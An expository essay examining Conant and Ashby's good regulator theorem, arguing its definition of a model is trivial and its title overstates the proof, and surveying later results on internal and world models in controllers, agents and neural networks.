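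Now suppose that the states rotate from s1 to s2 to s3 and back to s1. The regulator (r1, r2, r2) is still optimal because it still produces outcome a every time, but its actions now run r1, r2, r2, r1, r2, r2. The present state determines the next state, but r2 is sometimes followed by r2 and sometimes by r1, so the present action no longer determines the next action. The mapping is therefore not a homomorphism of the system's dynamics. The other optimal regulator, (r1, r3, r2), uses a different action for each state, so it preserves the rotation. The theorem does not distinguish between the two regulators, however the states change.

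Even (r1, r3, r2) follows the rotation only because it receives the state at every step. Thobani makes this point with a bicycle's suspension spring. The spring's length corresponds one-to-one to the height of the ground under the wheel, but nobody can use the spring to simulate the ground ahead, because all its information comes from the ground at that moment. A model that can run without such input is "decouplable", an idea Thobani takes from the philosopher Rick Grush. Thobani thinks partial decouplability may be enough for something to count as a model. Neither optimal regulator is even partly decouplable, since a rule from states to actions gives no action when it receives no state.

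The mapping also leaves out actions that the regulator doesn't take. This is the difference between a policy and a transition model, and it matters most when the goal changes. Suppose the goal is now b. An agent that knows the outcome table can see that r2 works in s1, r1 works in s2, and nothing works in s3. An agent that has only the list (r1, r2, r2) can't work out any of this. The list doesn't even record that the actions on it produce a. Thobani notes that many people who believe in internal models are attracted by this ability to consider the consequences of an action without taking it.

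It would be too strict to require every model to be a transition model, since a town map doesn't record the effects of actions either. But an agent that plans by comparing actions needs a transition model, and (r1, r2, r2) doesn't provide one. The list does record that r1 is a suitable response to s1. *Homunculomorphisms • 2* (2016), a blog post replying to a discussion of the internal model principle, separates the question of whether a regulator has knowledge of its system from whether that knowledge takes the form of a model. This distinction seems useful for describing (r1, r2, r2), which contains a little knowledge about what to do but no account of how the system works.

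Critics also want an inner state that stands for the system's state and guides the action. The rule (r1, r2, r2) doesn't determine whether a regulator meets this requirement, because different devices can follow the same rule. One such device has a detector for s1 wired to the lever for r1, and pulls the lever for r2 when the detector is off. Another records the exact state in a register and then looks up the action in a list. The theorem describes both devices in the same way, although only the second has an inner state that stands for the system's state, while the first detects only whether that state is s1.

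Conant and Ashby define R as the set of events *in the regulator*, such as events in a control tower or a hunter's brain. A defender could read R as an inner state, and R = h(S) as meaning that this state tracks the system. But R also combines with S in the outcome table to produce the outcome. The theorem therefore uses one variable for both the inner event and the action, so it can't show that anything inside the regulator represents the system's state before the regulator acts.

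Finally, a model should be able to be wrong. A map, for example, can show a bridge that collapsed years ago. By the 1970 definition, however, a regulator can't misrepresent its system, because h is whatever the regulator does. If a device takes r3 in s1, it counts as a flawless example of (r3, r2, r2), not a mistaken version of (r1, r2, r2). If it takes the wrong action in s1 only occasionally, its action is no longer a function of the state, and the definition doesn't count it as a model, even an inaccurate one.

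We can call an action mistaken only by a standard that doesn't depend on what the regulator does, such as the target outcome. If the aim is to produce a, then (r1, r2, r2) is right in every state, while (r3, r2, r2) is wrong in s1. For the device with the register, we can also explain the mistake. If it records s1 when the state is s2, the record is false, which is why the device takes r1 and produces b.

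### World models in neural networks

Neural network researchers have also needed a nontrivial definition of a model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose criteria that experimenters can test. Their definition, like Conant and Ashby's, relies on a structure-preserving mapping, and they say the spirit of Conant and Ashby's paper has inspired many people. But they say the theorem does not seem immediately useful or relevant to neural networks, partly because it depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. They don't list those premises, but an obvious candidate is the assumption that the regulator sees the exact state.

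They also reject the idea that good performance proves that a system has a model. A program could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of moves, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. So their definition concerns what happens inside the network.

The world is in some condition w, and an observation function α, such as a camera, turns w into the network's input. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into internal activity, and the second part, f₂, turns that activity into an output. The internal activity contains a world model M if a function g can read M off the activity, and the result agrees with a direct mapping φ from the world to M:

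φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every w.

Without further limits, this definition would be as easy to satisfy as the one with h, because one could pick any g and define φ as the right-hand side. Li and colleagues therefore require both φ and g to be simple in a sense chosen beforehand. For example, g might have to be linear, and φ might have to be understandable to a person.

Three further conditions rule out less obvious trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function can compute M from the input, since otherwise the data already contained the model. It is *emergent* only if no comparably simple function can compute M from the output, since otherwise the task required the network to compute M. It is *causal* only if M determines the output, or at least some aspect of the output that varies.

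Their main example is a network from 2017 that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers who built it found one neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when they fixed this neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron is therefore a causal model of the reviewer's mood, though not a complete one, because the mood doesn't determine the next character.

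These criteria distinguish between the two devices, even though both follow (r1, r2, r2). M indicates whether the state is s1 in the device with the detector, and the exact state in the device with the register.

| Condition | Detector wired to a lever | Register and list |
|---|---|---|
| Basic definition | met | met |
| Causal | met | met |
| Emergent | not met | met |
| Learned | not met | not met |

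Both devices meet the basic definition, and in both M determines the action. The detector's reading is not emergent because the action reveals it. The device takes r1 if the state is s1 and r2 if it isn't. The register's contents are emergent because r2 doesn't reveal whether the state is s2 or s3. But the register passes this test only because it stores a distinction that never affects the action. A constant regulator fails the causal condition because its output doesn't vary.

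The noisy regulator from the earlier comparison, which takes the wrong action in s1 once in a hundred times, would do better under Li and colleagues' criteria than under the 1970 definition. These criteria require approximate agreement rather than exact equations, because networks rarely compute anything perfectly. A world model that holds only approximately then explains only part of the system's behaviour. The criteria don't require a transition model, though. They cover only whether a network represents the state of the world, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions for later work.

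A regulator that receives the state itself cannot meet the condition for a learned model, provided that the same functions count as simple for the world and for the input. When the input is the state, α changes nothing, so the simple function φ that gives M for each state also gives M from the input. This applies to every regulator in the setting of the 1970 proof, however well it performs and however complex its internals are. A regulator can have a learned model by this standard only if its observations hide part of the state or present it in a form that no simple function can decode.

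## How far the title goes beyond the proof

Even if we accept the 1970 definition, under which any mapping from states to actions counts as a model, the title claims more than the proof establishes. Conant and Ashby partly admitted this in their introduction, where they write that the title gives away their conclusion, "but to it some qualifications are essential".

They then state the result in at least five ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

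| Statement | What it adds | Does the proof support the addition? |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem: the simplest optimal regulator's actions depend on the states through a mapping | (starting point) | yes |
| First comment: optimal regulators that are not models are all unnecessarily complex | a judgement on the regulators that the theorem leaves out | only through the definition of "simplest" |
| Abstract: a maximally successful and simple regulator must be isomorphic with the system, so making a model is necessary | no two states share an action, and somebody or something makes a model | no |
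| Title: every good regulator must be a model | optimal regulators that are not the simplest | no |
| Closing claim: the brain must model its environment | an organ that learns and acts over a lifetime | no |

The order is only rough because the title covers more regulators than the abstract but claims less about each of them. The title also conflicts with the first comment, in which Conant and Ashby say that not all optimal regulators are models. Reading "good" as "optimal and simplest", as *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* does, removes the conflict. But then a regulator that holds the outcome perfectly constant does not count as good if it tosses a coin between two equally effective actions.

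Readers have struggled to work out which of these claims is the theorem. In *The Internal Model Principle*, a January 2016 post on his blog Azimuth, the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote that he tried and "got stuck" because Conant and Ashby used basic notation in nonstandard ways and did not clearly state their hypotheses or conclusion. He offered a guess at the theorem's core instead.

His complaint about the hypotheses seems fair. The theorem holds under "very broad conditions", but a reader has to collect these from the proof: the fixed distribution p(S), the definition of a regulator as p(R|S), and the meaning of "simplest". Conant and Ashby also write the composition of mappings in three different ways. The conclusion is easier to find, since they state that a mapping h from S to R exists, but it is much weaker than the title suggests. One reader replied, "Really! This is the theorem?"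 when *A Straightforward Explanation* set it out plainly in 2024.

### "Every" and "the simplest"

Virgo and colleagues made this criticism in the peer-reviewed proceedings of the 2025 Artificial Life conference. They write that the 1970 paper "doesn't strictly succeed, even in its own terms" in showing what its title claims, because it establishes only that some good regulators are models. They credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing this earlier. Thobani states the result more exactly, saying that if an optimal regulator exists, then there is one whose action is a deterministic function of the state. He also doubts that this regulator is the simplest from a designer's point of view, since removing noise from a device can take extra work.

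The proof covers only the simplest good regulator, but the title's "every" is also correct when there are no ties, as in the mod 4 system, where different actions in the same state always give different outcomes.

In ordinary speech, "good" also covers nearly optimal regulators, which the theorem doesn't cover. For systems without ties, the result can be extended to some of them, because a regulator that almost eliminates the variation in outcomes is almost a mapping. The entropy H(Z) is the average of −log₂ p(z), and an average can't be smaller than its smallest term, so the most likely outcome must have a probability of at least 2^(−H(Z)). Without ties, at most one action produces that outcome in each state, so the regulator follows some fixed mapping at least that often. If H(Z) is 0.1 bits, it does so at least 93 percent of the time.

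With ties, nothing like this holds. Even a perfect regulator can choose between tied actions at random as often as it likes.

### "Isomorphic" and a mapping that merges states

The mapping h can send several states to the same action, which an isomorphism cannot do. In their comments on the proof, Conant and Ashby write that a regulator reading the disturbance must be a "homo- or isomorphism" of the system, but in the abstract they write only "isomorphic". Later writers have repeated the stronger word. Li and colleagues, for instance, summarize Conant and Ashby's interpretation as the claim that a minimal regulator must be an isomorphic model of its world.

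Thobani gives an extreme case from golf, in which the ground slopes so that the ball goes into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A player who always holds the putter at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, like the one that always plays r4.

There is no gap between the title and the proof if no action produces the same outcome in two different states. Every optimal regulator must then take a different action in each state, so its mapping doesn't merge any states. The mod 4 system meets this condition too. The running example doesn't, because r2 produces the target outcome in both s2 and s3.

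Merging nothing is only part of what an isomorphism requires, though. It should also preserve structure, and the obvious structure in the mod 4 system is addition. There are four perfect regulators:

| Actions in states 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Constant outcome | Preserves addition |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 3, 2) | 1 | no |
| (2, 1, 0, 3) | 2 | no |
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | 3 | no |

A regulator preserves addition if the action for the sum of two states equals the sum of their actions. State 2, for example, is 1 + 1. Under (0, 3, 2, 1), the action for state 1 is 3, and 3 + 3 is 2 after subtracting 4, which is the action for state 2. Under (1, 0, 3, 2), the action for state 1 is 0, so the action for state 2 would have to be 0 + 0, but it is 3. All four regulators work equally well, but only (0, 3, 2, 1) is an isomorphism with respect to the addition in the outcome table. One could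 make any of the others fit by inventing a different operation on the actions, but that would make the claim as trivial as the ones Newman objected to.

### Making a model and acting as a function of the state

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth criticizes the 1970 paper's summary as well as its title. The summary moves from "isomorphic" to "Making a model is thus necessary". The proof doesn't support that step, because it shows only that an optimal regulator can behave *as if* it had first worked out the state.

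The advice to designers has the same problem. Conant and Ashby tell their airport designer how to start: "A model will be needed; let's build one." But by their definition, the model is the regulator's own rule for choosing actions, so a designer who has built the model has already built the regulator. The airport designer has in mind a description of flights and delays, which someone could study before deciding what the control tower should do. Such a description may well be useful, but the proof gives no reason to think it necessary. Virgo and colleagues prove their own theorem about models, and they explicitly decline to draw this lesson for designers even from that theorem.

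This gap closes only if something forces the regulator to store information about the state before it acts. The 1970 setting has no such requirement, because the regulator receives the state and responds at once. Wentworth's final version of the theorem adds a delay and a penalty on storage for this purpose.

### Seeing the exact state

Conant and Ashby define a regulator as p(R|S), which lets it respond to the exact state. Wentworth complains that they don't tell readers this changes the problem they started with. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), which applies the theorem to idealized observers inside a network, notes that agents with partial observation and memory violate the assumption that a regulator can respond to the exact state.

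Suppose the sensor in the running example reports only whether the state is s1, and is wrong one time in ten, whatever the state. Of the nine deterministic rules for two possible reports, the one with the lowest outcome entropy takes r1 when the report is "s1" and r2 otherwise. It produces outcome a in only 90 percent of cases, and the entropy is 0.55 bits. By the concavity argument, no random mixture of the nine rules does better.

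In s1, this regulator takes r1 90% of the time and r2 10% of the time. Its action is a function of the sensor's report but not of the state, so by the 1970 definition it is not a model of the system. Yet no regulator using that sensor can do better. So when the sensor makes mistakes, the best available regulator can fail to be a "model", however simple its rule.

A coarse sensor that never errs causes a milder problem. If it can't distinguish s1 from s2 but always identifies s3, a deterministic regulator's action is still a function of the state. But the lowest achievable entropy rises from zero to 0.81 bits, so the regulator can't be one of the optimal regulators that the theorem describes. The gap disappears when the regulator's input identifies the state, for example when it reads the disturbance perfectly and the disturbance determines the state.

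Feedback creates a further difficulty. The main example in *A Straightforward Explanation* is a thermostat, with the outside temperature as the system state and the room temperature as the outcome. Richard Kennaway objected in the comments that an ordinary thermostat measures the room temperature, which it controls, and not the outside temperature. He concluded that the theorem excludes every control system that senses the variable it controls. The post's author replied that one can treat the thermostat as a chain of single-step problems, in which each action depends on the temperature left by the previous one.

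The chain is a reasonable description of a thermostat, but the theorem still doesn't cover it. The state at each step now has to include the current room temperature, and how often a given temperature occurs depends on how the thermostat behaved earlier. The proof assumes that p(S) is fixed whatever the regulator does, so the theorem wouldn't cover even a thermostat that could also read the weather.

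### From one decision to a learning brain

The claims about the brain lose their qualifications as the 1970 paper goes on. In the abstract, Conant and Ashby write that the brain must form models "so far as it is to be successful and efficient" as a regulator for survival. In the discussion, they say that any regulator must model what it regulates "if it conforms to the qualifications given". In the last sentence, they write that the brain "must" model its environment and that this can no longer be questioned.

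Conant and Ashby compare the brain with the heart. Hydraulic engineers know enough about pumps to say what a heart ought to do and to measure how efficiently it does it, and a theory of regulation would provide a similar standard for brains. But a standard for pumps doesn't prove that any particular heart meets it. Likewise, a theorem about optimal regulators applies to a brain only if the brain is optimal, which Conant and Ashby don't try to show.

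Conant and Ashby also claim in their abstract that the brain must proceed "in learning" by forming models, but their proof does not deal with learning. It compares finished regulators for a given outcome table and a given distribution of states. The closest it comes to learning is a comment about slowly changing conditions, where they write that the mapping h "will change appropriately" as p(S) changes. The proof supports the claim that a new best mapping exists after each change, but not that the regulator will find it.

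Brains also face decisions that affect one another. For example, what an animal eats today changes how hungry it is tomorrow. Conant and Ashby partly address this by allowing their variables to depend on earlier times, so that regulation can involve memory if one defines the sets suitably. One could also treat an animal's life as a single decision, with every disturbance it will ever meet as the state and its whole sequence of responses as the action, but the proof would then let each response depend on disturbances that haven't happened yet. The theorem would be true of an optimal squirrel that buries exactly as many nuts in autumn as the coming winter requires, but no real squirrel can know that number in advance.

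The proof would apply to the brain only if the brain were an optimal regulator of the simplest type, its senses identified the system's state exactly, and its actions did not affect which states come up later. Even then, it would show only that the brain always responds to the same state in the same way, which is also true of a simple reflex.

Conant and Ashby hoped that a proof would predict ways of working that experimenters could look for in the brain. Their lemma does predict something similar. If an animal regulates optimally and sees the exact state, its behaviour in that state can vary only between actions that lead to the same outcome. Experimenters could test this, but a positive result would be evidence of good control, not of a model.

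### From "be" to "contain"

The title says that a good regulator must *be* a model. Many later writers have changed this to *contain*, or put the model inside the regulator in some other way. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, a glossary entry, offers both at once: "must be (contain) a model". Some dated examples:

- In 2013, Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada cited the theorem as proof that the brain needs internal models. Thobani points out that they meant representations with which one can imagine possible futures.
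- In 2025, Alicea and colleagues attributed to Conant and Ashby the claim that every good regulator "must contain a good approximation of that system".
- In 2026, *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* introduced the theorem as the claim that effective controllers "must internally model their environment". Its formal statement, just below, is that the simplest optimal regulator is a homomorphic image of the system, which places nothing inside the regulator.

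Changing "is a model" to "contains a model" adds a claim about the regulator's insides, though it probably seems like a harmless clarification because it is odd to say that a thermostat *is* a model of a room. A regulator that contains a model needs some inner part, M, whose condition depends on the system's state and guides the action. The 1970 theorem has no such variable. We can always let M be the action itself, but then every deterministic regulator contains a model and the new wording adds nothing. If M has to be a separate part that keeps track of the system, the proof can't show that it exists.

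Neither property implies the other. The wire that copies a dial's position to a pointer is a model by the 1970 definition, but it contains no separate part that keeps track of the dial. If the device that records the exact state in a register tosses a coin to choose between r2 and r3 whenever the register holds s2, it still contains an accurate record of the system and regulates perfectly. But its action is not a function of the state, so it is not a model by that definition.

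The internal model principle may be partly responsible for the change. According to the post *the internal model principle a straightforward explanation*, the principle is usually stated as saying that a regulator's structure includes a dynamic model of its environment, though the post warns that every word of this needs a footnote. The principle does concern a controller's internal states and how they change over time. But it rests on assumptions that Conant and Ashby don't make, so its wording doesn't apply to their theorem.

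### A more accurate sentence

If the theorem needs a one-sentence summary, this one is closer to the proof:

*If a regulator sees the exact state of a system and cannot change how often each state occurs, it can make the outcome as predictable as possible by taking a fixed action in each state.*

Each part of the sentence has a job:

- "Sees the exact state" is the assumption hidden in p(R|S). With a sensor that makes mistakes, the best regulator may act differently on two occasions when the state is the same.
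- "Cannot change how often each state occurs" keeps p(S) fixed. This leaves out ordinary feedback, opponents that adapt, and most of what a brain does.
- "Can" replaces "must", because other regulators may do equally well by choosing at random between tied actions. It also replaces "every", since the proof guarantees only that at least one such regulator exists.
- "As predictable as possible" stands for the lowest entropy, H(Z). The word "good" would suggest that the outcome is desirable, and the proof doesn't require that.
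- "A fixed action in each state" describes the mapping h. It rules out randomizing but allows the same action in several states, or in all of them, so it doesn't suggest an isomorphism.

The sentence doesn't use the word "model". Anyone who wants to restore the word has to define it as more than a fixed action in each state, and then prove that a good regulator needs a model in that stronger sense.

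## Later theorems that ask more of a model

Several researchers agree that the 1970 definition of a model is too weak, but think Conant and Ashby were right to expect a link between regulating a system well and modelling it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, remark that "some imagination is needed" to draw the popular lesson from the actual theorem. They describe their own result as a "more precise, causal good regulator theorem".

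Three regulators from earlier sections will serve as test cases. The regulator (r4, r4, r4) always produces outcome a without using the state. The regulator (r1, r2, r2) is right for the task of producing a, but doesn't specify what to do if the task changes. The regulator (r2, r1, r1) never produces a. All three are deterministic, so each is a model by the 1970 definition.

### A memory that has to serve many tasks

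Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first gives the regulator an input X in place of the state. He then lets X be noisy and scores the regulator by expected utility, the average value of its outcomes, instead of entropy. The regulator's best response now depends on the posterior, P(S|X), which is the probability of each state given the input. If two inputs have the same posterior, the same responses are best for both, so a regulator without unnecessary complexity responds to them in the same way.

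This result handles the noisy sensor described earlier, which errs one time in ten. A report of "s1" makes s1 90 percent likely, and the opposite report makes it 10 percent likely. The best regulator's action is a function of this posterior, not of the state. Wentworth was unsure whether the result also holds for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later covered that case.

The condition is still weak, because a regulator that ignores its input also responds in the same way to equal posteriors. Wentworth's final version therefore adds a delay. The regulator sees X and stores a summary of it, M. Later it receives a second input, Y, which sets the task, and it must act on M and Y alone. It has to perform every task optimally while storing as little information as possible. Under these conditions, Wentworth proves that

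M(X) = M(X′) exactly when P(S|X) = P(S|X′).

The memory distinguishes two inputs exactly when their posteriors differ. If two inputs have the same posterior, storing the difference between them would waste memory. Wentworth assumes that if their posteriors differ, at least one possible task has a different best response for each, so the memory has to distinguish them. Because of this assumption that the tasks are rich enough, not every deterministic regulator qualifies.

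This assumption is demanding, even in the running example. Suppose the regulator sees the exact state, and the task may be to produce a, b or c. The regulator can still merge s2 and s3 in memory. If the task is to produce a, r2 works in both states. If the task is to produce b or c, the regulator can use r1, which gives b in s2 and c in s3, and no action does better in either state. The regulator has to distinguish s2 from s3 only if we add a task such as "b is best, a is second best and c is worst", for which the right action is r1 in s2 and r2 in s3.

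Noise makes richness harder to achieve. Suppose one reading makes s1 90 percent likely and another makes it 80 percent likely. If the task is to produce a, the regulator takes r1 after either reading. If the task also offered a safe action that always scores 0.85 points, the regulator would take r1 after the first reading, where r1 averages 0.9, and the safe action after the second, where r1 averages 0.8. The theorem requires a task that separates the two in this way for every pair of different posteriors that can arise.

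Wentworth concluded that M has to store exactly the posterior. A commenter on his post correctly objected that the memory alone doesn't determine the posterior, since different systems can lead to the same memory. Suppose two sensors report whether the state is s1, and one is wrong 10 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The regulator needs one bit of memory with either sensor, and the bit doesn't show whether the posterior is 90 or 80 percent. The regulator's choices do show this, because it prefers r1 to the safe action only with the more accurate sensor. The commenter therefore attributed the posterior to the memory and strategy together.

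The richness assumption also comes close to stating the conclusion. If different posteriors call for different actions in some task, an optimal regulator obviously has to keep track of which posterior it has. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* treats results of this kind as corollaries of Wentworth's earlier theorem that a probability distribution is the smallest summary that keeps everything relevant. The reply quoted earlier, almost certainly by Wentworth, partly accepts that his own version is trivial. It gives no reasons, but the closeness of the assumption to the conclusion would be a good one.

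The theorem has a more informative conclusion but covers far fewer regulators. It excludes regulators that can look at X again when the task arrives, since they need no memory, and regulators that store more than they need or perform some tasks slightly badly. Readers quickly applied the result to neural networks, with training data as X, the network's weights as M and a new case to classify as Y. This fits the two stages well, but trained networks make some errors and store more information than they need.

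### Reproducing the motion of a signal

The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle in 1976. It requires part of a controller to change over time in the same way as the signal the controller tracks or cancels.

Suppose a draught lowers a room's temperature by d = 8 degrees and a heater raises it by u, so the error is e = d − u. The heater's controller sees only the error. If it has no memory and sets u = 4e, the room settles where e = 8 − 4e, which leaves it 1.6 degrees too cold. The error can't reach zero, because the heater would then switch off. A fixed rule that supplied 8 degrees of heat at zero error would cancel this draught exactly, but would not cancel a 5-degree draught.

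Now let the controller keep its last output and add half the current error to it at each step:

u(t+1) = u(t) + e(t)/2.

The error falls from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and so on towards zero, and it would also approach zero for a steady draught of any other size. Once the error has gone, the heater keeps supplying 8 degrees although its input is zero. The stored output stays constant by itself, as the draught does, and in this sense is an internal model of the draught.

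The controller has to match the kind of disturbance it faces. If the disturbance alternates between +8 and −8 degrees, this controller ends up with errors of about 10.7 degrees, which is worse than leaving the heater off. A controller that reverses the sign of its stored output at every step, u(t+1) = −(u(t) + e(t)/2), halves the error each time.

*Some Remarks* gives a version of the general argument for a single feedback loop. Engineers describe signals and devices with Laplace transforms, which are functions of a variable s, and the points where a transform becomes infinite are its poles. A signal dies away only if all its poles have negative real parts. If W(s) is the signal to be tracked or cancelled, C(s) the controller and G(s) the system, the error is

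E(s) = W(s) / (1 + C(s)G(s)).

A constant signal has a pole at s = 0, which has to disappear from E(s). The denominator can cancel it only if C(s)G(s) also has a pole at s = 0, so the controller must have one if the system doesn't. The controller that accumulates the error has this pole.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The system and the controller are linear, so that doubling a signal doubles its effect.
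- The loop is stable, so the error dies away.
- The signal persists, and the system doesn't reproduce it unaided.
- The controller acts on the error. A heater that could measure the draught directly could match it without any memory.

Francis and Wonham's general version of the internal model principle also requires regulation to keep working when the system's parameters change slightly. Virgo and colleagues cite the principle as an example of a generalization whose strong assumptions limit where it applies.

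Determinism is not enough here because the error has to go to zero for every signal of a given kind, not only for one draught. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A controller that added three times the error instead of half would contain the same model of a constant signal, yet the error would go from 8 to −16, 32 and −64.

The model can also contain very little information. The accumulator reproduces what all constant signals have in common, but holds nothing that distinguishes a draught from an open window. *Some Remarks* argues that the proof only shows that two notions of containing a model are equivalent. That slightly understates the result's value, since an engineer who knows the principle knows which component to add.

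### Recovering a model from behaviour

Richens and Everitt look for the model in how an agent behaves when conditions change. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and adapts it when told that the environment has changed.

An example shows how such adaptation can reveal a probability. An agent decides whether to carry an umbrella and scores a point if the decision fits the weather, which it can't see in advance. If it leaves the umbrella at home, we learn only that rain is less likely than not. Suppose an experimenter then announces that a machine will make it rain with probability 1 − q, and that otherwise the weather will take its usual course. If the usual chance of rain is p, the new chance is 1 − q + qp, and the best decision changes when this equals one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, we can infer that p is 0.2.

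The same method can reveal causes. Fever and infection go together, but a drug that lowers a fever need not cure the infection. A doctor who knows only how often the two occur together will misjudge patients who have taken the drug. Richens and Everitt use a similar example, in which a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already been treated. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

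In the theorem, a "model" is a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a graph showing which variables directly influence which others, and each variable's probabilities given its direct influences. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the values of the others. Richens and Everitt show how to reconstruct the network for every variable that influences the agent's utility, using policies that are optimal under all local interventions and random mixtures of them. If the policies are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the loss of utility when that loss is small.

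They add that this holds for "almost all" decision tasks. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers, as when a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average. They also assume that the observer knows the utility function and, mainly to simplify the proofs, that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment.

A further assumption rules out the trivial cases by requiring that no single policy be optimal under all probabilities in the environment. This excludes the constant regulator (r4, r4, r4), because r4 is always right. It also excludes (r1, r2, r2), which produces the outcome a however often each state occurs. If the goal is to maximize expected utility, the assumption excludes any regulator that sees the exact state, because such a regulator can choose the best action in each state whatever the probabilities. The theorem therefore does not apply to the setting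 of the 1970 proof.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the goal instead of the environment. Their agent acts over many steps in a world with finitely many states. It observes the world fully and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. The model is a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state.

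They extract it by offering the agent either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp with probability 0.3. Before pulling the lever ten times, the agent has to commit to the lamp lighting either "at most k" or "more than k" times. With k = 2, "more than 2" is the better choice, with a 62 percent chance of being right. With k = 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65 percent chance. An observer who sees the agent switch between k = 2 and k = 3 can estimate the probability at about 0.3 without pulling the lever.

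Longer bets give finer estimates. Let δ be the agent's failure rate, so that it achieves every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true transition probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the lever and a perfect agent, the error is at most about 0.065 at depth 101. The error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows, even for an agent that often fails.

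For agents with only one-step goals, Richens and colleagues prove the opposite, that an optimal agent's policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. The agent's choice of one lever over another shows which is more likely to light the lamp, but the probability for either lever could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. They conclude that such agents need no world model, and they say outright that a deterministic policy isn't meaningful evidence of one. The 1970 theorem also concerns a single step, so this strongly supports the triviality objection, and the support comes from people who share Conant and Ashby's aim.

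They also tested the method on a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. Even so, the recovered model's average error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives for competent agents.

Richens and colleagues show that the policy determines a transition model, but they note that this doesn't establish that the agent uses one, for instance to plan. A huge lookup table with the right entry for every goal and every history would "contain" a world model in the sense of their title. That sense seems acceptable if the question is what information the agent has, but not if it is how the agent works.

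Two papers from 2026 extend the result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes) extends it to agents that randomize, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because the choices of an agent that tosses a coin for every bet reveal nothing, yet it wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent.

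Cifuentes also allows hidden states, even a world in which all states look the same. The result still holds there because the goals refer to the true states and set no deadline, so an agent can wander at random until it has completed the required attempts. Its only real decision is the opening bet, which it can't get right without the relevant probability. Cifuentes concedes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world, and that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

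*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes good average performance instead of competence at every goal. Suppose an event has probability 0.8 and the agent bets against it with probability w. The agent's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.6w, a relative loss of 0.75w. If the relative loss is at most 3 percent, the agent makes the wrong bet at most 4 percent of the time.

The same calculation gives a result about memory that resembles Wentworth's but doesn't require a perfect agent. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the event has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent whose memory merges them has to bet the same way in both cases, and its average loss is 37.5 percent, so any agent that does better must distinguish the two histories in memory.

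Nayebi has to exclude sets of tests in which one answer is nearly always right, because an agent that always gave that answer would do well without predicting anything. He identifies this as a pitfall of the original theorem. He also proves that simple bets for or against an event can't fully reveal what a partially informed agent expects, since an agent would make the same bet whether it thought the event had a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to vary that chance. The lottery serves the same purpose as the safe action worth 0.85 in the example for Wentworth's theorem.

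These results are much less general than the good regulator theorem. They apply only to agents that take goals or announced changes as an input and respond well to a specific family of them. A thermostat with one setting does neither, so the results don't cover it, however well it regulates.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues still make a claim about every good regulator, but they distinguish between *being* a model and *having* one, following Seth and Tsakiris. A regulator is a model if its behaviour mirrors the system's, as under the 1970 definition, and it has a model if its inner states stand for beliefs about the system.

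The mapping h assigns an action to each state, so each action corresponds to the set of states that lead to it. For (r1, r2, r2), action r1 corresponds to {s1} and r2 to {s2, s3}, so a regulator that takes r2 can be interpreted as believing that the state is s2 or s3. Virgo and colleagues similarly link the agent's internal state to beliefs about the environment, but they also require those beliefs to change sensibly over time.

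Their agent has an inner state x, which fixes its action and which changes with each sensor reading. An observer chooses a "good set" G, containing the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R inside G that the combined system never leaves once it is in it. The observer then interprets the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

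ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

These beliefs must update consistently. Someone who started with the beliefs ψ(x), knew the action and saw the sensor reading could rule out some environment states. The agent's new beliefs must include every state that remains possible, but they may also include states that could have been ruled out, which amounts to forgetting.

Suppose the states of the running example rotate from s1 to s2 to s3 and back to s1, and success means producing outcome a. A device with a detector for s1 has two inner states, "on" and "off", and takes r1 when on and r2 when off. Its beliefs are {s1} when on and {s2, s3} when off. If it is off and the detector stays off, a careful reasoner would conclude that the state had moved from s2 to s3. The device's belief is still {s2, s3}, which is less specific than that conclusion but consistent with it.

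A device with no sensor could also succeed by stepping through three inner states in time with the system, taking actions r1, r2 and r2. Its beliefs would be {s1}, {s2} and {s3} in turn. These beliefs would be right only if the device and the system started in matching states, which is why the definition refers to a set of starting points from which regulation succeeds.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about its environment according to which its goal is always met. The requirement that R stay inside the good set excludes failing regulators. Without it, any agent could count as believing only that the environment is in some state.

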